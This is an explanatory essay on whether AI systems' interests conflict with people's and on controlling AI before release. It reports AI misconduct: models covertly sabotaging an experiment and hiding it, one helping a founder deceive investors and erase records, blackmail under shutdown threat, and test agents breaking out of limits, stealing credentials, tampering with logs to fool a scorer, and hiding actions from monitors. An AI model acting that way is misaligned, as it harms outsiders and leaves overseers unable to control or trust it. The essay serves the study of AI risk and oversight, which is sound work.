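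Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it secretly made the procedure ineffective and reported a routine success. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked directly whether the team had run the approved version. Kimi K2.6 hid a much smaller action in one run. The other ten models never acted covertly, but many interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, which never used blackmail in the repeat, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team.

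Open interference is less dangerous than secret sabotage because people can reverse it, but the agent still overrode a decision that wasn't its to make. Its apparent reason was concern for another model, a motive that none of Bostrom's five instrumental goals would explain.

An AI can also harm people by obeying. In another of the fictional scenarios, a founder who was closing his company asked GPT-5.5 to tell eleven investors how much money remained for them. The files showed that he had paid himself $35,000 and that his lawyer hadn't approved the figure. GPT-5.5 sent the notices, wrote a reassuring reply to an investor who questioned the amount, and removed the payment from the records when asked. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment. In another run, it told the lawyer and, against the founder's wishes, warned investors.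 Whichever side the agent took, it acted against someone else's interests, so asking whether an AI's goals conflict with people's interests requires specifying which people.

### Organisations of agents

Companies increasingly have several AI agents work on one task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether a group of agents behaves as ethically as a single agent running the same model. The researchers used twelve scenarios in which business success conflicted with ethical conduct. In ten of them, the AI acted as a consultancy advising a client, such as a bank that wanted higher profits. The researchers based these ten on cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law.

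The other two were programming tasks. One was to build a system that recommends news articles, where false stories attracted more views. The other was to write a policy for treating possible sepsis in intensive care, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home. The researchers measured the percentage of false articles recommended and of sepsis cases missed. Another model scored the consultancy's proposals on how well they served the client and how well they followed the ethical guidelines Anthropic had published for its models.

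On average, organisations of agents running Claude Opus 4.1 did better than a single agent on the business measures and worse on the ethical ones. In the consultancy scenarios, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on a 1-to-7 ethics scale. Single agents refused the work more often, which explained part of the gap, but 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them found the same kind of gap.

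Dividing the work seems to explain much of the result, because it removed some of the objections that would have restrained a single agent. An agent that dealt only with costs gave little attention to how the whole plan would affect people. When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. No agent needed different goals from those it would have had alone, and none gained power at the public's expense.

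Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model shows this gap. They designed the programming tasks so that no solution could do best on both measures. The study therefore compares how single agents and groups handle a conflict, but doesn't measure how often conflicts arise in real work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find weaknesses in software, with weaker safeguards than those on its public products. For each task, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but the agents that broke into the company had found ways around both limits.

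Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents soon worked out how to produce the required data without exploiting the flaw. But they had read that the scorer, the program that marked their work, would also check how they got the data. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted the data and passed, so they gained nothing from the attack.

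OpenAI invited METR, an independent research organisation, to examine what the agents did and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than steal answers. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave the scorer as a reason in their written reasoning, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 mentioned shared equipment or login credentials. Agents could give several reasons. An AI system did the counting, and METR didn't have time to check it in detail.

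OpenAI's explanation changed during the investigation. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* points out that the company's first account, in July, described agents intent on obtaining test solutions. OpenAI's August account still lists looking up solutions among the main causes, alongside the agents' worries about the scorer. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test and thought Hugging Face might have useful information.

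Hugging Face suffered much of the harm. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own programs on 41 of its servers and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also took over parts of OpenAI's own systems and a workspace belonging to a customer of Modal, another company. Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also broke into real systems during tests.

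The agents' conduct fits parts of Bostrom's list well. OpenAI found that some stopped asking what would help with their own task and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Nobody had told them to seek these things. The agents' pursuit of them also seems to have had limits. One of the leading agents apparently lost interest in the attack after finding no link to the programs it had to exploit. METR thinks activity declined partly for lack of useful results and partly because many of the agents had stopped running.

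The agents were less attached to their own survival. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their run or ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help others. These agents often had little to lose, since they were low on computing time or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. We would expect this if they valued survival only as a means to passing their own test. But agents also helped others with completely different tasks, which that goal doesn't explain.

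### Opposition or indifference?

The agents were trying to get information, and Hugging Face was harmed because it lost control over who had it, as in the earlier example of the computing centre's passwords. The agents gained nothing from the harm itself. OpenAI might have largely prevented the conflict by truthfully telling the agents that the scorer wouldn't check their methods, which would have removed their most common reason for the attack.

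Some cooperation was possible. Before the attack, some agents asked the owners of private datasets for access, and a few received it. Others got no answer or found no way to ask. Hundreds of agents joined the attack once it seemed to offer a quicker route. In a few cases they traded favours with each other, but they offered Hugging Face nothing.

"Indifference" describes most of this better than "opposition", but it isn't quite right, because many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting the company's machines but continued its intrusion. When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner through a system the agents had taken over, another vetoed the idea as manipulative. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. One agent set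 them aside, writing "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

So the agents behaved as if they gave outsiders some weight, but less than they gave passing the test. Christiano argued that a tiny concern for people could be enough for an AI to spare them when it would give up almost nothing by doing so. Here the agents believed that they might fail the whole task if they left Hugging Face alone, and their concern mostly failed to restrain them. They sometimes respected a limit when doing so barely hindered the task, as with the email.

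METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered reporting what was happening, but none that tried. Some thought it wasn't their job, while others saw no easy way to do it. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They put much more effort into tampering with records of their own actions, but they did so to deceive the scorer.

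People can also become direct obstacles, like the executive in the blackmail scenario. Lynch and colleagues mention a real case in which a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected an agent's contribution. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Their goals conflicted, at least over whether the library should include the agent's code, but the agent would have gained nothing by attacking him if he had accepted the code.

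### Are the tests fair?

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming, the secret pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers who had raised apes like children collected impressive anecdotes but seldom asked how often an ape would produce a meaningful phrase by chance. Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

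Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in studies of AI. Researchers report striking transcripts without comparison conditions, describe models in terms suited to human minds, and don't say in advance what would count as scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and said that nothing else mattered. When the model disabled a means of oversight, they counted this as scheming, but it may simply have been following its instructions. Summerfield and colleagues think the risk may be real and that researchers should therefore demand better evidence.

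The newer experiments answer some of these criticisms. *From 8B to Frontier* compared five sets of instructions and counted outcomes over a hundred runs. The same plot led some models to blackmail almost every time and others never, so the plot alone doesn't explain the behaviour. The plot may still be unrealistic, since an executive is unlikely to leave evidence of an affair where the system they are about to shut down can find it. A model that recognises the scenario as a thriller may just be continuing the story.

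Lynch and colleagues openly looked for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, and tuned the sabotage scenario mainly on two models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini acted covertly in 11 of 20 runs, but this therefore doesn't show how often it would sabotage real work, and a low rate in another model may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would lead it to sabotage. Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It acted covertly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test doesn't obviously explain the sabotage, but the numbers are too small to rule it out. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell a test from real use, as well as whether they sabotage safety research.

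The attack on Hugging Face involved real servers and stolen data, so its effects can't be dismissed as role-play. But the agents' environment contributed a lot to the attack. Their task was hacking, so they were already looking for weaknesses in computer systems, and the impossible tasks gave them no legitimate way to succeed. Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong argued that such tasks are well known to produce cheating, and that developers should stop using this test. OpenAI accepts that the agents had no safe exit. It also found that training had rewarded earlier forms of cheating, and that its normal public safeguards could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test.

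This changes the explanation for the harm more than its importance. Companies will keep giving agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, often without knowing it. An agent that can't succeed honestly can still stop and say so, but the agents here seldom did. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI itself called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

The investigation also had limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for an analysis only of events between 7 and 13 July, although the agents' misconduct began earlier and continued later. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, though that model had carried out about 5 per cent of the activity. In at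 least one case, an AI reading the transcripts played down a deceptive act. The broad course of the attack is still well supported, but these limits make it hard to know how unusual the attack was or how much more harm the agents would have done to reach the same goal.

### From present systems to a superintelligence

The incident weakens Thorstad's hope that a superintelligence would learn enough about morality to accept shutdown rather than disempower humanity. Present models have learned a good deal about morality, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face correctly described their conduct as unauthorised but carried on anyway. A superintelligence might be better motivated, but its better motivation would have to come from something other than knowing what people consider wrong.

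It would be just as hasty to treat these agents as small versions of a superintelligence that takes over the world, because their goal was to pass a test that would end within days. They didn't have a long future to benefit from trade or suffer for a bad reputation, so they had no reason to consider what people could offer them later. A patient AI with a lasting goal might treat Hugging Face better or worse, depending on whether it expected to need the company again.

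Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 has nothing like a 99 per cent chance of seizing control of the world, so researchers can't infer from its refusal to blackmail an executive what it would do if it had that chance. They can tell a model that nobody is watching, but a model that doubts them is still responding to the possibility that somebody is. The only way to make the temptation more convincing is to increase the danger.

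The fall in blackmail rates between generations shows that developers can quickly change how models behave in particular conflicts. But Anthropic knew about the blackmail scenario when it trained its later models, and nobody can train a model on every conflict it will meet. The same generation of models still interfered with experiments without permission and helped a founder deceive his investors. With a superintelligence, developers would depend on that training carrying over to situations that neither they nor the model had met.

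People could also still stop the agents in July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and those that remained could do little except tell each other that their credentials no longer worked.

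## What does the answer imply for controlling AI before release?

Hugging Face could shut the agents out in July because they weren't strong enough to stay in. People might not get a second chance with a stronger AI, and this is the main reason for controlling one before its release. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A very capable AI's interests would conflict with people's.
2. If it could act freely, it could win.
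3. People couldn't undo the loss.
4. So tests, limits and approvals have to work before the AI can act freely.

### If interests conflict only in part

The argument for controlling AI before release requires only some chance that an AI would do better by taking what people have than by making a deal, even if it shares most of their goals. A chess program's aims in a game are strictly opposed to its opponent's, but nobody needs to control it before release, because the loser can set up the board again. An AI that agreed with people about almost everything, but would permanently seize the electricity supply to settle the rest, would be far more dangerous.

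Partial conflict makes that chance smaller. It also gives people a reason to release the AI. If an AI's interests were completely opposed to theirs, they would have little to gain from releasing it, however good the safeguards. But if an AI might cure diseases, people lose potential benefits with every month of delay, and they have to weigh that loss against the danger of releasing it.

The third premise matters most because it determines whether people can learn by trial and error. If a new medicine turns out to have bad side effects, doctors can stop prescribing it and treat the patients. Developers can likewise release an AI, watch what it does and correct its faults, as long as they keep control of it. If the AI might take permanent control, they have to find its faults before release.

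### An illustrative decision

Suppose, for illustration, that releasing an AI carries a 5 per cent chance of a loss of 100, where 100 stands for everything people could lose. Controls would halve that chance, but the delay would cause a loss of 1.

Controls reduce the expected loss by 2.5, from 5 to 2.5, which is more than the loss from the delay. If the chance of disaster is only 1 per cent, they reduce it by 0.5, which is less than the loss from the delay. They break even at 2 per cent.

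If people could later repair nine tenths of the damage, the loss would be 10 instead of 100. At a 5 per cent chance of disaster, controls would be worth 0.25, and they would be worth using only if that chance exceeded 20 per cent.

Suppose the 5 per cent chance of disaster comes from a 25 per cent chance that the AI tries to take control and a 20 per cent chance that it succeeds if it tries. If its interests overlapped more with people's, the chance of an attempt might fall to 15 per cent. The chance of disaster would then be 3 per cent, and controls would still reduce it by 1.5 percentage points.

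Controls can be worth using and still leave too much danger. If companies released twenty such AIs, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 64 per cent. Controls that halved the risk from each AI would only reduce this to 40 per cent.

Thompson cites an estimate by the economist Charles Jones (2025) that it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces in a year, to avert catastrophic risks from AI. That 1 per cent is far less than the delay costs in the example. If everything people could lose is worth twenty years of output, 1 per cent of one year's output is only 0.05 on the example's scale. Spending that much to halve the danger would be worth it if the chance of disaster were anything above 0.1 per cent. So two people can agree on how dangerous an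 AI is and still disagree about controlling it, because one expects control to cost some money and the other expects it to delay most of the benefits of AI.

Thompson also cites models in which delay looks worse. In one by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), faster technological progress can reduce the danger because it brings safety measures sooner. In an earlier model by Jones, explosive growth is worth risking humanity's existence only if people still gain a great deal from extra wealth when they are already rich, or if they expect AI to lengthen their lives considerably.

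Thompson complains that this research ignores a misaligned superintelligence's incentives and assumes it would harm people. In the example, that assumption would put the chance of an attempt at 100 per cent. The chance of disaster would rise to 20 per cent, and controls would reduce it by 10 percentage points.

### Could control cause the conflict?

As Salib and Goldstein argue, an AI has a reason to act first if it expects its owner to delete or retrain it. Testing before release makes the developer more likely to discover a misaligned AI, so the testing could provoke an AI that would otherwise have remained peaceful.

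Suppose the controls in the example cut the AI's chance of success from 20 to 10 per cent, but also provoke it, raising the chance that it tries from 25 to 35 per cent. The chance of disaster is then 3.5 per cent, instead of the 2.5 per cent it would be without the provocation. Controls therefore reduce the chance of disaster by 1.5 percentage points instead of 2.5, and the net gain after subtracting the losses from delay is 0.5 points. The table shows the net gain from controls at other levels of danger.

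| Chance of disaster without controls | Net gain from controls | Net gain if controls also add one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4% | 1 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | −1 |
| 1% | −0.5 | −1.5 |

In the last row, controls would raise the chance of disaster from 1 to 1.5 per cent because of provocation, so they would be harmful even if the delay itself did no harm.

But a full percentage point is probably too much to add for an AI that was unlikely to attack in the first place. If the 1 per cent came from a 5 per cent chance of an attempt, controls would have to triple that chance. If they raised it by two fifths, as in the example with a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the danger would still fall, from 1 to 0.7 per cent. In general, controls that halve an AI's chance of success reduce the danger unless they more than double the chance that it tries. A failed attempt may do serious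 damage, but it also gives people warning while they can still respond.

Some evidence suggests that control can provoke current AI systems. Threats of shutdown led some models to blackmail, and worry about the scorer drove much of the attack on Hugging Face. But neither case shows that weaker controls would have improved behaviour, and OpenAI had already relaxed its usual safeguards for the test that led to the attack.

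Whether an AI resists control probably also depends on what it would lose by complying. A patient AI loses little if its developer restricts its access for a few months, but it may lose everything it wants if the developer deletes or retrains it. A developer could therefore keep strict limits but promise to store any model that failed its tests instead of deleting it. This would give a misaligned AI less reason to fight, provided it believed the promise and thought it might run again.

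### Control, trade or both

The case for putting control first is that people can't bargain with an AI that could take what it wanted. Salib and Goldstein's argument for AI rights doesn't cover an AI that powerful. So for as long as people want to rely on deals, someone has to keep AIs from becoming that powerful or from acting freely.

On this view, developers should withhold access and abilities from an AI until they have good evidence that it is safe, and stop if they can't get that evidence. Its weakness is that a misaligned AI gets nothing in return, so if it expects people to control it forever, it has no reason to cooperate once it thinks it can escape.

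Those who prioritize rights and trade for AIs think that control creates the motive for conflict. Under their approach, a company would have to give up some of what it owns by letting an AI make contracts and keep its earnings, even if deleting the AI and training a better one would be more profitable.

Salib and Goldstein would grant these rights by the time the first AI becomes strong enough to threaten people. They think rights would add to the danger only if the AI were already moderately powerful, could use its rights to become much more powerful, and ended up with no reason to fear people or trade with them.

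They conclude that rights are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, but this depends on their assumption that such an AI would almost certainly attack without rights. If the chance of an attempt were 25 per cent, as in the example above, rights would prevent far fewer attacks.

Salib and Goldstein expect that people would withdraw the rights after a frightening event, such as a failed takeover attempt, even if AIs had become part of everyday life. This is plausible, but it assumes that the first serious attempt fails.

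The two approaches can also work together. Salib and Goldstein would attach limits on self-improvement and weapons to AI rights. They also suggest requiring AIs to keep records of how they use computing power and to give regulators copies of themselves. Another possible rule would forbid AIs from getting better at certain jobs that people still did best, so that AIs would keep needing people. Penalties would depend on how much the offence helped the AI become ungovernable, because there might be no harm to measure yet.

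An off switch wouldn't have to be perfect to make such a bargain work. Suppose an AI values control at 100, failure at 0 and peaceful trade at 60. If an attack has an 80 per cent chance of success, the AI does better to attack. An off switch that worked half the time would cut that chance to 40 per cent, and the AI would do better to trade. If it valued trade at only 30, the same switch wouldn't be enough. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, since losing those chips might hurt AIs much more than people.

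A combined approach would be the hardest for developers, who would have to stay able to stop an AI and also persuade it that they wouldn't do so without good reason. It still seems the best of the three approaches if control comes first, because people can give a controlled AI more freedom later but may never regain control of one they freed too soon.

### When does release happen?

If safeguards have to work before an AI can act freely, they have to work as soon as it can run programs and might reach other people's computers. This can happen before customers have access, which is what developers used to mainly mean by release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test that no customer could access.

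OpenAI's rules already addressed part of this problem. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* set two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model that reached "High" needed safeguards before the company deployed it. One that reached "Critical" also needed them during development, whether or not the company planned to deploy it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's progress into three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in closed environments. It then lets employees use the model for practical work, and later makes it available to outsiders. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

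Treating release as a series of stages is more realistic than treating it as a single moment, because the model gains access to more of the world at each stage. But earlier control is harder in some ways. Developers know less about a model they are still training, and its behaviour may change before they finish. They also have to let a model act to find out what it does, so testing always involves some of the danger it is supposed to prevent.

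### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which it published in August, says that the company stopped many research uses of its most advanced models immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, then restarted them one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

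Another pause followed in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work restarted on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), teams of AI agents spent part of the pause trying to break out of OpenAI's closed environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before training resumed.

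Eleven days is a small delay for that much information, but the company judged for itself when it was safe to continue. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a trial review earlier in the year, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

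OpenAI also decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its most capable public model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

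OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision normal because the model wouldn't have been good for users. He may be right, since few people want an assistant that misleads them about its work. If so, the company also has a commercial reason to control such a model. It would have much less commercial reason to hold back a misaligned AI that served its users well until it was strong enough to stop doing so.

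The company hopes to train later models from the same base model. This would give an AI that wanted to keep its goals a reason to hide them during testing. Nothing suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra had such a plan, but a more capable model might understand what happens to models that fail testing.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document why a run is safe before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

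A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Without one, critics have to show that a model is dangerous before anyone stops it, and by then it may be too late. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not models that employees or customers were using.

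In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice.

In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. The same blogger, thezvi, welcomes the November agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of this promise. Apollo says that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

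Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

### Laws and shared standards

A developer may have too little reason to wait even when waiting would be best overall. In the example, controls reduce people's expected losses by 2.5, and the delay causes a loss of 1. If the developer bears all of the loss from delay but only a tenth of the loss from any disaster, controls reduce its own expected losses by just 0.25, so it does better to release the AI at once. Waiting also achieves less if a rival will soon release something equally dangerous.

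Laws can change this calculation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and the European Union's AI Act covers "systemic risks" from general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies both. The company assesses and reduces these risks for its released models, and in some cases for models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might evade oversight. This covers more than public release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, before release or internal use.

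Courts may also make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawsuits can encourage companies to take more care, but they depend on working courts and on damage a company can pay for, and after an AI takeover nobody would be left to collect.

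The outside assessments are based partly on a voluntary agreement rather than a law. OpenAI says they support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the American government and several AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable a superintelligence may become compared with people. InfoCom reports that the company wants developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of ability. Shared standards would let careful companies keep working without falling behind careless ones. A few hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed laws on the pace of AI development.

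OpenAI argues for limits because even an AI with exactly the intended goals could escape human control if it became far more capable than people could understand. Such an AI might treat people well, but people would no longer make the decisions. Anyone who wants people to keep making them has a reason to support limits, even if people and AI want the same things.

The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. It would measure ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that companies would find it hard to compare their scores and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published scores for its models but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.
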